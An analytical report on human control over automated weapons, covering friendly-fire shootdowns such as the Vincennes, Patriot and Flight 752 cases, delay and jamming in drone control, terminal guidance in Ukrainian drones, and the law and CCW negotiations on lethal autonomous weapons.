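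The Defense Science Board and Hawley disagree more sharply about what people can do. The Board recommended more operator oversight and control. Hawley agrees that operators need more ways to influence an engagement, but thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He argues that putting an inadequately trained crew in charge of such a system makes it fully automated in practice. In the F/A-18 case, commanders had already added a human check, but it failed because of a misunderstanding. This supports Hawley's caution, but does not show that a well-trained director would have made the same mistake.

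Neither account establishes the exact causes. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to do so, and its full report is classified. Hawley writes that the Army has since accepted that Patriot can be wrong and has changed its training, but that similar incidents still occurred in later tests. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley notes that there is often too little time to request permission to fire at a ballistic missile, so the restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat.

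### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq that night, and its forces expected a counterstrike, according to Echo Live's *Iran blames misalignment and bad communication for shooting down Ukrainian jet*.

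The operator was using a Tor-M1, a mobile missile unit with its own radar. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reports that the unit had recently moved and that its direction readings were wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner was flying north-west, on a heading of 309 degrees, but World of Aviation reports that the unit read this as 056 degrees, so the aircraft seemed to be approaching from the south-west. Unlike the crew of the *Vincennes*, the operator had wrong data, and he took the airliner for a threat heading toward Tehran.

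According to Janes, the operator tried to tell the air-defence coordination centre about the target within 30 seconds of detecting it. Recordings indicate that the centre never received the message. The centre had cleared the flight for take-off four minutes earlier, so a working link might have exposed the alignment error. WGBH's *Iranian Report Details Chain of Mistakes in Shooting Down Ukrainian Passenger Plane* (2020) instead reports that the operator notified his command, which never responded. A failed link and an officer who ignores a warning need different remedies, and Iran's July 2020 report did not explain why communication failed.

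OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors* quotes the Iranian rule that an operator who cannot reach the centre and receives no order to fire must not fire. The rule should have protected the airliner when the operator got no answer, but he fired anyway. This was an in-the-loop arrangement, and it depended on the operator's obedience because no lock on the launcher enforced the rule. The broken link also removed the centre's chance to correct him.

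He also had time to reconsider before firing again. Rappler reports that he fired the second missile 30 seconds after the first because the target was still on its course. Iran's investigators thought he could have recognised the target as an airliner despite the wrong direction data. He could have stopped either shot, and the coordination centre could probably have stopped the first if his message had arrived.

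Iran's final report blamed the misaligned radar and the operator's error, according to Dowling (2021). A Canadian government team put more of the blame on the operator's superiors. In *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, the team concluded that the operator had probably failed to align the unit, or to notice the error during the six hours after deployment. It also argued that the error, which it put at about 105 degrees, should have been obvious to his immediate command. The chapter *Command and Control Failures* adds that a military coordination centre had civilian flight data, but Iran provided no evidence that anyone sent the data to the missile unit.

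The Canadian team's criticism is persuasive about the command's responsibilities but less certain about what each officer did. Iran disclosed too little about the unit's place in the chain of command, so the team had to reason from standard military practice and Iran's stated procedures. Such reasoning can establish that a system lacked a safeguard without identifying who failed to provide it.

### The shootdowns of 2026

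Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026, early in the Iran war. On 4 December, another American aircraft shot down an F-16 in the Middle East. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that the pilot ejected and was in good condition. US Central Command said on 6 December that the shootdown had followed drone and missile threats from Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that a full investigation was under way.

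The Pentagon attributed the F-16's loss to "incorrect targeting", its new term for friendly fire, which does not identify a human or technical error. Toropin's account gives no cause for the Kuwaiti shootdowns either. Early official accounts can also be wrong, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* shows by comparing Fogarty's findings with Crowe's first statement about the *Vincennes*. Crowe had wrongly described the airliner as flying too fast, diving and outside its normal air corridor. There is not yet enough evidence to include either 2026 incident in a comparison of causes.

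### Too little time, misreading and broken communication

The older accidents do not sort neatly into types, because each involved more than one kind of failure.

| Case | Time | Misreading | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | Less than a minute for the final decision | People misread mostly correct data | The airliner did not answer, and the record shows no warning from the *Sides* |
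| Tornado | About a minute | Software misclassified an aircraft and the crew accepted it | The battery had no direct link to headquarters |
| F/A-18 | Little or none between the order and the launch | Software reported a missile that did not exist | An order to prepare acted as an order to fire |
| Flight 752 | 30 seconds between the two missiles | The operator misidentified a target that appeared in the wrong direction | His message did not reach the centre |

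More time would most clearly have helped in the Tornado case, since the software would probably have corrected itself. It might also have helped on the *Vincennes*, but the crew already had several minutes to read the altitude shown on their consoles. A rule required the operator who shot down Flight 752 to wait as long as necessary. People can choose the wrong target even with days to plan. Technology and Society gives the example of the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Faulty maps and a flawed review had led planners to mistake the embassy for a Yugoslav supply warehouse.

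Better communication would most clearly have helped Flight 752, because the coordination centre knew about the flight. The admiral who approved the *Vincennes*'s attack had a working radio but no independent information to send back. People can also fail to pass on necessary information even when the link works. In 1994, American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. According to Technology and Society, a controller on a radar plane was talking to the fighters but did not know that someone else on the same plane had given the helicopters permission to enter the area.

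Every case involved a misreading, but the source differed. On the *Vincennes*, where Aegis had the correct altitude, a machine that checked the crew's claims against its own data might have helped. In the Patriot cases the machine was the source of the error, so people needed to check it. The Tor-M1 operator needed information from outside his own unit, because both his display and his judgement depended on the unit's alignment. None of these cases supports a general rule that the human or the machine should make the final decision. As on the *Gettysburg*, a second check helped little unless it used different information from the first.

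The crews of the *Vincennes* and the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado took silence as a sign of hostility, as the *Gettysburg*'s crew did later. Crews in combat have reason to suspect a silent aircraft, since an attacker would not reply either. But a missing reply is weak evidence of hostility when friendly equipment often fails or civilians are unlikely to hear the question.

### What accident records leave out

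Accident reports alone can't show how often supervisors stop mistaken attacks, because investigators usually start work after a weapon has hit the wrong target. An attack that a supervisor stops may leave no wreckage, deaths or public report. Suppose one crew receives 100 wrong recommendations to attack and stops 95, while another receives five and stops none. Each crew would have five accident reports, all describing a supervisor who failed to prevent the attack, although the first crew stopped nearly all its mistaken attacks and the second stopped none.

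*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of people's role in air-defence systems, has the same limitation. Its main cases are Flight 655, Flight 752, the Patriot errors and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, all of which ended in mistaken shootdowns.

There is some evidence of mistaken shootdowns that were avoided. On the morning of the Flight 655 shootdown, the *Vincennes* challenged an Iranian patrol aircraft, which replied that it was on a search mission and would stay away, and nobody fired at it. The Canadian team thought it very likely that the Tor-M1 unit had checked earlier flights with its command on the night it shot down Flight 752. If so, the same operator, with the same misaligned equipment, may have let several airliners pass safely. The Register quotes a witness who described a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting through a door and shouting, "Don't shoot! Don't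 shoot!" This is only an anecdote, but an accident file would miss that kind of intervention.

The choice of denominator also affects how dangerous a system seems. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. Those two losses are about 0.005 percent of the 41,000 coalition flights. The first figure is more useful to a commander deciding whether to trust an alarm, and the second to a pilot estimating the danger of a flight. Neither shows what share of wrong alarms crews caught, because nobody has published the total number of wrong alarms.

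Stopping an attack can also cause harm. In June 1988, the US warship *Halyburton* repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The airliner turned as the ship directed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft. The ship's attempt to avoid one danger had created another, but a count of mistaken shootdowns would leave out the incident.

Records of mistaken attacks also leave out the harm caused by waiting when a threat is real. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate *Stark* by mistake. US commanders in the Gulf then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty lists the *Stark* among the influences on Rogers's decision the following year. The Patriot restrictions of 2003, by contrast, protected aircraft but weakened missile defence. An armed force that learns only from its latest disaster may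 therefore reduce one kind of error while making the other more likely.

Tests could provide some of the missing numbers, because observers can record every wrong recommendation, including those the crew rejects. Hawley reports that in operational tests, Patriot crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script. But he doesn't say how many mistakes there were or how often a crew caught one.

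## Battlefield evidence from remotely controlled drones

Accident investigators study engagements that went wrong, but some drone crews keep figures on ordinary missions. Most of these drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person steers them throughout the flight. The crews' figures still show how delay and lost links weaken human control in war, and why armed forces have begun to let software steer the last part of the flight.

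### Why satellite control is slow

When a pilot in Nevada flies a drone over the Middle East, each command crosses ground networks, goes up to a satellite and comes down to the aircraft. Video and flight data take the same path in reverse, as Thirtyacre explains. The pilot therefore sees events late, and the commands sent in response reach the aircraft after a further delay.

Some of this delay comes from distance. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, orbits at about 35,800 kilometres. A command has to travel up to the satellite and back down, which takes at least 0.24 seconds at the speed of light, and the drone's video takes as long to return. *UAV Command and Control, Navigation and Surveillance* (2018) gives a round trip of half a second, compared with 10 to 30 milliseconds for satellites in low orbit. Video compression, computers and ground networks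 add to both figures.

Reported total delays for American drones are much longer. SatNews (2009) gave a delay of two seconds. An early Predator squadron commander quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Division of Labor* put it at six seconds. The figures may refer to different equipment or different parts of the loop, so they are better evidence that the delay was long than of its exact length. Both exceed the 1.25 seconds that Thirtyacre considers the limit for flying by hand.

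### Landing from near the runway

A pilot can tolerate such a delay while a drone circles at altitude, but landing requires quick corrections close to the ground. So for years the US Air Force kept crews near the runway to launch and land its drones over a direct radio link, while crews in the United States flew the rest of the mission. "The time delay is not optimal for taking off and recovering aircraft," a Predator pilot told U.S. Air Forces Central.

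Milliman, in *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing*, describes how US Navy engineers added delays to simulated landings until operators lost control. "I make my input but it doesn't respond, so I input more," one operator said. When all the commands then took effect, he overcorrected the other way, producing the oscillation that feedback theory predicts. The operators crashed hundreds of times. Milliman wrote before the team had analysed its data, so the article does not give the length of delay at which operators lost control. It suggests that people adapt to delay and need time to readjust. The same operator had to pull over while driving home from a test because everything seemed to happen faster, and a rule barred operators from flying a real drone for 24 hours after a simulator session.

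The direct link removed most of the delay, but it could still fail. U.S. Air Force investigators describe an MQ-9 Reaper that touched down normally under a local crew's control and lost its radio link three seconds later. The accident cost $21.5 million.

The other remedy is to let the aircraft land itself. Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009) reports that the US Army was already doing this, while the Air Force still relied on local pilots. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment* reports that in July 2021 a Reaper took off and landed by itself at distant airfields while a crew in Nevada supervised by satellite. The pilots in the test had never landed a Reaper before. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* adds that students now learn the procedure, and that a human crew must still monitor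 the flight's safety. The satellite link was no faster than before, but the onboard computer made the corrections that were too urgent to send over it.

Munguia, in *SLR*, notes another benefit, which is that the Air Force needs fewer people and less equipment in places an enemy can attack.

Low-orbit satellites may shorten the delay. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, says early tests show a significant reduction and that such links can serve every phase of flight. The company has a commercial interest, but a shorter delay is plausible because the satellites are close to Earth. Fast links can still be unreliable, however. In 2026, disruptions to Starlink, a low-orbit network, threatened Ukraine's progress in shooting down jet-powered drones, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026).

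### Delay in small radio-controlled drones

The most common Ukrainian-built attack drone is a small first-person-view (FPV) drone, whose operator wears goggles showing the view from its camera. The signal travels only a few kilometres, so distance adds almost no delay. Most of the delay comes from processing the video. PySDR's *Analog FPV Video Signals* explains that analogue systems do not compress the picture, so the operator sees it almost instantly.

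Published figures for video delay on civilian equipment range from about 25 to 175 milliseconds. *Embodied Flight with a Drone* (2017) measured 48 milliseconds for an FPV camera and goggles. Model Aviation's *Digital FPV is here* gives 25 to 35 milliseconds as the best case for one digital system. In *AirSwarm* (2025), compressed video sent over Wi-Fi from a cheap drone was delayed by about 175 milliseconds, although the drone hovered only ten metres away. Commands reached it in about 26 milliseconds.

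*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, lists signal delays of two to three seconds among the difficulties that pilots of first-person-view (FPV) drones face. At an assumed speed of 20 metres per second, a drone would travel 40 to 60 metres in that time. If the pilot's own lag is 0.2 seconds, the crossover model allows a crossover frequency of at most about 0.7 radians per second, which is too slow to follow a turning vehicle. Crews do hit moving vehicles under manual control, so the two-to-three-second figure probably describes poor conditions or unusual links rather than the normal delay of an FPV drone.

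### Links lost near the target

For many crews, losing the link is a bigger problem than delay. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months with a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and kept statistics on its missions. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that enemy jamming caused 31 percent of the team's sorties to fail. Ukrainian jamming that the team hadn't been warned about caused another 3 percent of failures, and interference from other drones caused at least 3 percent more.

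The link is weakest during the drone's final approach, when the operator needs it most. Hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends, and the operator may be 10 kilometres away. Portable Russian jammers described by CSIS also block signals within 200 to 300 metres of valuable vehicles or positions. At 20 metres per second, a drone enters this zone 10 to 15 seconds before impact, and from then on the operator can neither steer it nor call it off.

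Some operators respond by flying the drone higher, pointing it at the target and letting momentum carry it the rest of the way. Jajcay writes that this makes small targets such as doorways much harder to hit. It also means an attack can become impossible to call off even when the drone has no onboard guidance.

Friendly soldiers also jam drones. When Ukrainian infantry heard a drone, they often switched on a portable jammer without waiting to find out whose drone it was. The *Gettysburg*'s crew faced a similar choice between waiting for identification and acting at once, although jamming a friendly drone usually means losing only the drone.

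### Control through a cable

A fibre-optic drone avoids jamming because it unrolls a thin cable that carries the commands and video. Light crosses 10 kilometres of glass fibre in about 50 microseconds, so the cable itself adds no noticeable delay. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these drones now make up 70 percent of those used by the National Guard, one part of Ukraine's forces, up from about a fifth.

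The operator of such a drone can in principle change course until impact, but the cable can snag, and the drone cannot easily double back or circle a target without tangling it. An operator who doubts what is on the screen can therefore steer away but may be unable to go around for a second look.

Fibre also allows the drone to land beside a road and wait for hours until a vehicle passes. The operator has plenty of time before the vehicle appears, but in experiments tired soldiers' attention lapsed during dull watches of this kind.

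Jajcay, who had not used fibre-optic drones, wrote in 2025 that they cost about twice as much as radio-controlled ones and that several operators resisted using them. The National Guard's later figures suggest that these drawbacks mattered less than jamming.

### Hit rates with and without onboard guidance

Another way to counter jamming is to let the drone fly the final approach by itself. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and locks onto it. Onboard software then steers, though the pilot can still make small adjustments if the radio link still works. Manufacturers told CSIS that one widely used system can strike vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres per hour.

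The table gives the published success rates.

| Missions counted | Success rate | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Most FPV missions flown by hand | 10–15% | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| Highly skilled pilots flying by hand | 30–50% | Front-line operators, to CSIS |
| Strikes without onboard guidance | 10–20% | Military and company interviewees, to CSIS |
| Strikes with onboard guidance | 70–80% | Military and company interviewees, to CSIS |
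| One team's sorties, flown by hand | 43% | Jajcay |
| The same team, counting requests it had to decline | 20–30% | Jajcay |

The claim that guidance makes a strike three or four times as likely to succeed comes from the third and fourth rows. Several of the people who confirmed it had an interest in the result, because companies sell the guidance systems and Ukraine's armed forces want investment in them. Bondar's study had no direct sponsor, but it relied on what these people told her.

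The guided drones' success rate would be less than double Jajcay's 43 percent. Neither baseline is clearly right. Jajcay's team may have been unusually good, and most of its targets had already been hit by another weapon. He counted a sortie as successful only if the drone identified and hit the intended target and its charge exploded, whereas operators of the guided drones expect an impact within a "reasonable radius", so hitting a tank away from its weakest point may still count as a success.

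If guidance had turned every sortie that Jajcay's team lost to enemy jamming into a hit, the team's success rate would have risen from 43 to 74 percent. That is within the reported range of 70 to 80 percent, but it is close to a best case. Jamming can cut the link before the pilot has found a target, which leaves the drone with nothing to lock onto. Guidance also would not have prevented the faulty charges that failed to explode in about 10 percent of sorties.

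A deeper problem with the comparison is that nobody is known to have randomly assigned guided and unguided drones to similar missions. Crews might save the more expensive guided drones for good weather and large, visible vehicles, which would raise the hit rate even if the software did nothing. A count that starts at lock-on would also omit every drone lost on the way. Jajcay had no guidance system to sell, but his figures come from one team, and he does not give the number of sorties. If there were 100, chance alone could easily move the result by ten percentage points either way.

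Rates from one front also go out of date as jammers and drones change. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that lessons from Ukraine do not necessarily apply where the geography and missions differ. Guidance probably helps against jamming because the drone no longer needs a link during its final approach, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The larger problem with hit rates as evidence about human control is that they do not measure how often the operator chose the wrong target, or tried to stop an attack and could not. Experiments that count only hits have the same problem.

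### What guidance does to the chance of calling off an attack

Onboard guidance removes two of the problems described in earlier sections. The software corrects the drone's course without waiting for a radio signal, and the pilot no longer has to aim by hand under fire. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. However, that training covers operating the system, and learning to tell a soldier from a civilian on a blurred screen may take much longer.

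The drawback is that an operator cannot call off a self-guided drone once the link is lost. If jamming cuts off a drone that a pilot is steering by hand, the attack usually fails, but a self-guided drone continues its attack.

The time the pilot loses depends on how far from the target the drone locks on. According to CSIS, target recognition now works at an average of about 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions, compared with 300 metres earlier. At 20 metres per second, a drone needs 50 seconds to cover 1 kilometre. The pilot has about 37 seconds after lock-on to change their mind if jamming begins 250 metres from the target, and no time if the link fails just after lock-on. In 50 seconds a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 75 metres, far enough to reach a parked vehicle that stood alone when the pilot approved the strike.

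A longer lock-on range protects the attack from jamming but increases the time between the operator's approval and impact. It also makes the legal duty to cancel an attack when circumstances change harder to meet. CSIS writes that operators can override the autonomous functions, but they need a working link to do so.

Guidance might still be safer in some cases, because a drone that tracks the chosen truck is less likely to hit a nearby house than one that falls toward the truck on momentum. This advantage depends on the software tracking the right object, and CSIS notes that current systems have trouble with bad weather and with fast or camouflaged targets. Fibre-optic control lets the operator recall the drone despite jamming as long as the cable holds, so it may be the better option where its range and limited manoeuvrability are acceptable.

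### Following a target and choosing one

A drone that searches an area, picks a vehicle and attacks it without further human action is an autonomous weapon system under the definition used here. A drone that follows a vehicle its pilot selected is not, because a person has chosen the target. The two may look the same in a video of the last few seconds, so footage of a drone that dives after losing its radio link does not show which kind it was.

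There is good evidence for the first kind. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI-based functions in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) cites Bondar's estimate that the armed forces aimed for at least half of their 2025 purchases to have such guidance. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), another Washington research group, described drones with limited functions such as target lock and terminal guidance as a step toward drones run fully by AI.

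There is much less battlefield evidence from weapons that find, select and attack targets by themselves than from remotely controlled drones. In 2025 CSIS found that Ukrainian systems typically did not do all three without human help. Even when dozens of ground robots and FPV drones attacked without infantry near Kharkiv in December 2024, people steered the machines remotely. By November 2026 activists were saying that drones able to strike independently had been used in some cases, though not widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The activists want a treaty against such weapons, and armed forces have reasons to keep quiet about using them, so the number of uses is unknown.

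The two kinds may differ little technically. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that it was testing software to identify targets automatically. It hoped to combine this with its guidance so that a pilot would only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map.

Long-range drones can use a lot of automation after people have chosen the target. Planners give the operator of a Lyutyi, which strikes deep inside Russia, a 15-to-20-page document that sets out the target and the mission minute by minute. The drone flies parts of the route by itself, and CSIS describes its final approach as mainly manual. Most human control over such a strike is therefore prior control, exercised before launch.

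### Fatigue and stress in drone crews

Ukraine's armed forces give fatigue and stress as reasons for more automation, and interviewees told CSIS about harsh weather and the danger of a counterattack. These accounts are believable, but they do not measure how many strikes failed because a pilot was exhausted.

Most of the figures in American accident records come from the early years of the Predator. Aviation Today (2005) describes an Air Force review of 221 military drone accidents from 1994 to 2003, which found that human factors played a part in 133, or 60 percent. An earlier Defense Department study had blamed human error for only 17 percent, and other studies had given 34 to 51 percent. Much of this variation probably comes from how reviewers classify cases such as a tired pilot responding badly to a failing engine.

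FlightGlobal reports that human factors caused 12 of the 15 most expensive Predator crashes from 2004 to 2006, whereas mechanical faults caused 12 of 15 accidents from 1997 to 2003. This shift could occur without crews making more mistakes, because human error accounts for a larger share of accidents when engines become more reliable. Robert Herz, one of the researchers, blamed rushed training, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. His explanation suggests that inexperience mattered at least as much as fatigue.

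USAARL (2004), a review by the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, looked more directly for strain. It included fatigue and workload among the possible causes of drone accidents and found that no single human factor was responsible for all of them. Fatigue may still have contributed to some. Most of the Reaper accidents in *Road to Wings*, a U.S. Air Force handbook for student pilots, happened in combat operations or during launch and landing. Workload is often high at those times, but a small mistake can also destroy the aircraft.

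These records link human error to crashes, not to attacks on the wrong target, and they do not isolate strain as the cause. Surveys of exhaustion or trauma among drone crews measure harm to the crews' health, so they would not show whether strain leads to mistaken attacks. To connect strain with mistaken attacks, researchers would need to record how long each crew had worked and slept, which strikes it approved or called off, and which of those decisions were wrong.

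## What law and diplomacy require of human control

No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so armed forces that use them must apply the rules that govern any attack. Diplomats wrote the most relevant of these rules in the 1970s, when few weapons could select a target without human input.

### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions attackers must take to protect civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack. "Feasible" usually means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

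The duty to cancel an attack has practical effect only while someone can still stop it. In the missile example at the start, the operator had 15 seconds after launch to send an abort command. Nobody can recall a mortar shell once it is fired. The law cannot reasonably require an impossible recall, but it can require more care beforehand, and Article 57 also requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapon. On a road that civilians use, a commander who could send a fibre-optic drone, which the operator can steer until impact, would arguably need a good reason to send a drone that nobody can call off.

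An attack can also consist of several shots. When the crew can no longer stop the first, they can still hold back the second. The operator who shot down Flight 752 could have done this in the 30 seconds between his missiles. A weapon that strikes several targets in turn is therefore easier to reconcile with Article 57 if a person can stop it between strikes.

The words "becomes apparent" are harder to apply. Once jamming has cut the link to a self-guided drone, nothing more can become apparent to its operator. Read alone, the phrase would favour attackers who deliberately avoided knowing. The same article requires "constant care" to spare civilians, which makes deliberate ignorance hard to defend, but it does not specify how closely anyone must watch.

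Engineers might program a weapon to break off an attack when its camera detects a red cross. That could help its users meet their legal duty, but it would not make the machine responsible. Al-Monitor (2026) notes in an account of the UN talks that the law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines.

Article 57 protects civilians, so it does not cover friendly-fire cases such as the *Gettysburg* and the Patriot errors. The United States and Turkey have not joined the protocol. Customary law still binds such states, and a 2005 study of it by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) includes a similar duty to do everything feasible to cancel an unlawful attack. But states disagree about which rules are customary. According to a United Nations transcript from September 2026, Turkey refused to treat the legal duties in that month's expert report as settled custom.

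### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's main rule is in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no formal definition. According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates.

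The directive is more specific about testing and the operator's console. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Those conditions could include an exhausted crew, but the directive does not require one. The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. The console must be easy for a trained operator to understand, show the state of the system, and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A console that left its crew unaware of a fault in the identification equipment, as on the *Gettysburg*, would seem to fall short of these requirements.

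The directive also bars an uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact from attacking targets that no operator has selected. The weapon may continue toward a target already selected by an operator, so the directive permits the kind of self-guided final approach that Ukrainian drones use.

Supervised defences against fast attacks are exempt from the senior officials' review, but not from the requirements on judgment and testing. A good argument for the exemption is that a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. Its limit to materiel targets protects people only if the system classifies targets correctly, and the Patriot system that destroyed the Tornado misclassified it.

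The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and noted that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to the Chinese-language Xinhua report *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026).

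### The Red Cross and targets that change

The ICRC wants binding rules that go beyond existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate and limit. It also proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. A further rule would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles.

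Both proposals address decisions that become outdated before the weapon strikes. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A tank seldom changes status this way, but a person can within seconds, by surrendering or being wounded. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons.

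The restriction to military objects would do less about misidentification. The crew of the *Vincennes* believed they were firing at an F-14, which is military by nature. A machine that made the same mistake would classify the aircraft as a military object, so the restriction would not prevent it from firing.

In 2021 the ICRC also called for effective human supervision, with "timely intervention and deactivation". That comes close to requiring a veto window, but the ICRC gave no figure for "timely".

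### The negotiating text

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts to draw up elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), without settling whether it would be binding. Over the next three years the group met formally for 30 days and worked from a draft called the rolling text.

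The GGE on LAWS's draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should put the weapons under a responsible chain of command and have a human assess the legal obligations. They should also limit the types of targets, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out by itself.

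Limiting how long a weapon can operate keeps the original decision to use it from getting too far out of date, and limiting the number of engagements reduces the damage done before a late veto takes effect. Suppose a weapon can attack a new target every 5 seconds, and its operator needs 12 seconds to notice a mistake and stop the weapon. Two more attacks will follow the first wrong one, unless the weapon has to wait for approval after each attack. But these limits do not give a supervisor time to prevent the first mistake, because a weapon confined to one square kilometre for ten minutes could still fire one second after it detects a target.

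The UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on autonomous weapons lists what states consider necessary for human control, including the ability to interrupt or deactivate a system and the ability to change its mission. The list, which the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) reproduces, does not specify how late in an attack these abilities must remain available.

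Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* explains that in the December draft, the chair moved human judgement and control from a section on existing law to one on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move suggested that human control might be a new duty. Turkey rejected that reading in September 2026, stating for the record that references to human judgement and control set no standard beyond existing law and do not require constant direct control.

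### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The wording on reliability changed repeatedly. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected that the chair had dropped a requirement that effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". By July the draft again included a similar requirement, and the ICRC urged states to keep it.

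According to a Washington Post investigation that Tan summarises, American and Russian diplomats pushed through large changes on the last day of the September session. The deletions included requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a person review AI-identified military targets before a strike. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. The Post relied on documents and three unnamed people. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, supports the general account. In it, Austria's delegate publicly complained that a few delegations had deleted important paragraphs and made fundamental changes "at last minute".

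The deleted provision for reviewing targets matters most for a weapon's supervisor because it would have put a person in the loop wherever AI identified the target. It would have been hard to apply to the fast defensive systems that the Pentagon exempts from senior review, which may be one reason to oppose it.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that the report still requires control and human judgment and specifies how people exercise them. He also listed a requirement that users be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. This is a weaker demand than predictability, because a user might understand that a weapon behaves erratically.

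In den Bosch also clarified which weapons the report covers. The definition includes a weapon that picks its own targets within a category, but it can exclude one that attacks a particular formation chosen by the people responsible for the attack. The Pentagon draws a similar distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The clarification does not settle the earlier case of the tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives.

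### Why states disagree

Supporters of a treaty argue that governments wrote the existing laws of war without automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria told the preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Others point to gaps in accountability when a machine selects the target. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that either supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

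Many of these states favour what diplomats call a two-tier approach, described in *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025), a joint working paper. This approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of others. Human Rights Watch wants the prohibition to cover every system that inherently lacks meaningful human control. Under the December draft, states should ensure such control, but Human Rights Watch complained that the draft would not ban systems for lacking it.

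Russia argues that existing law applies in full to autonomous weapons and that nobody has made a convincing case for additional restrictions. It accepts human control as an important way to comply with the law but wants each state to choose what form that control takes. It also expects these weapons to reduce harm to civilians. That may be true of some guided drones, but the published hit rates from Ukraine do not measure how often drones struck civilians.

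The United States prefers voluntary norms. In comments to the UN quoted by the Lieber Institute, it argued that "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context, and that computers may perform some functions better than people. The *Vincennes* accident gives the second claim some support, because the crew misreported an altitude that Aegis had recorded correctly. But that claim is a better argument against requiring a person to perform every function than against requiring someone to be able to stop an attack.

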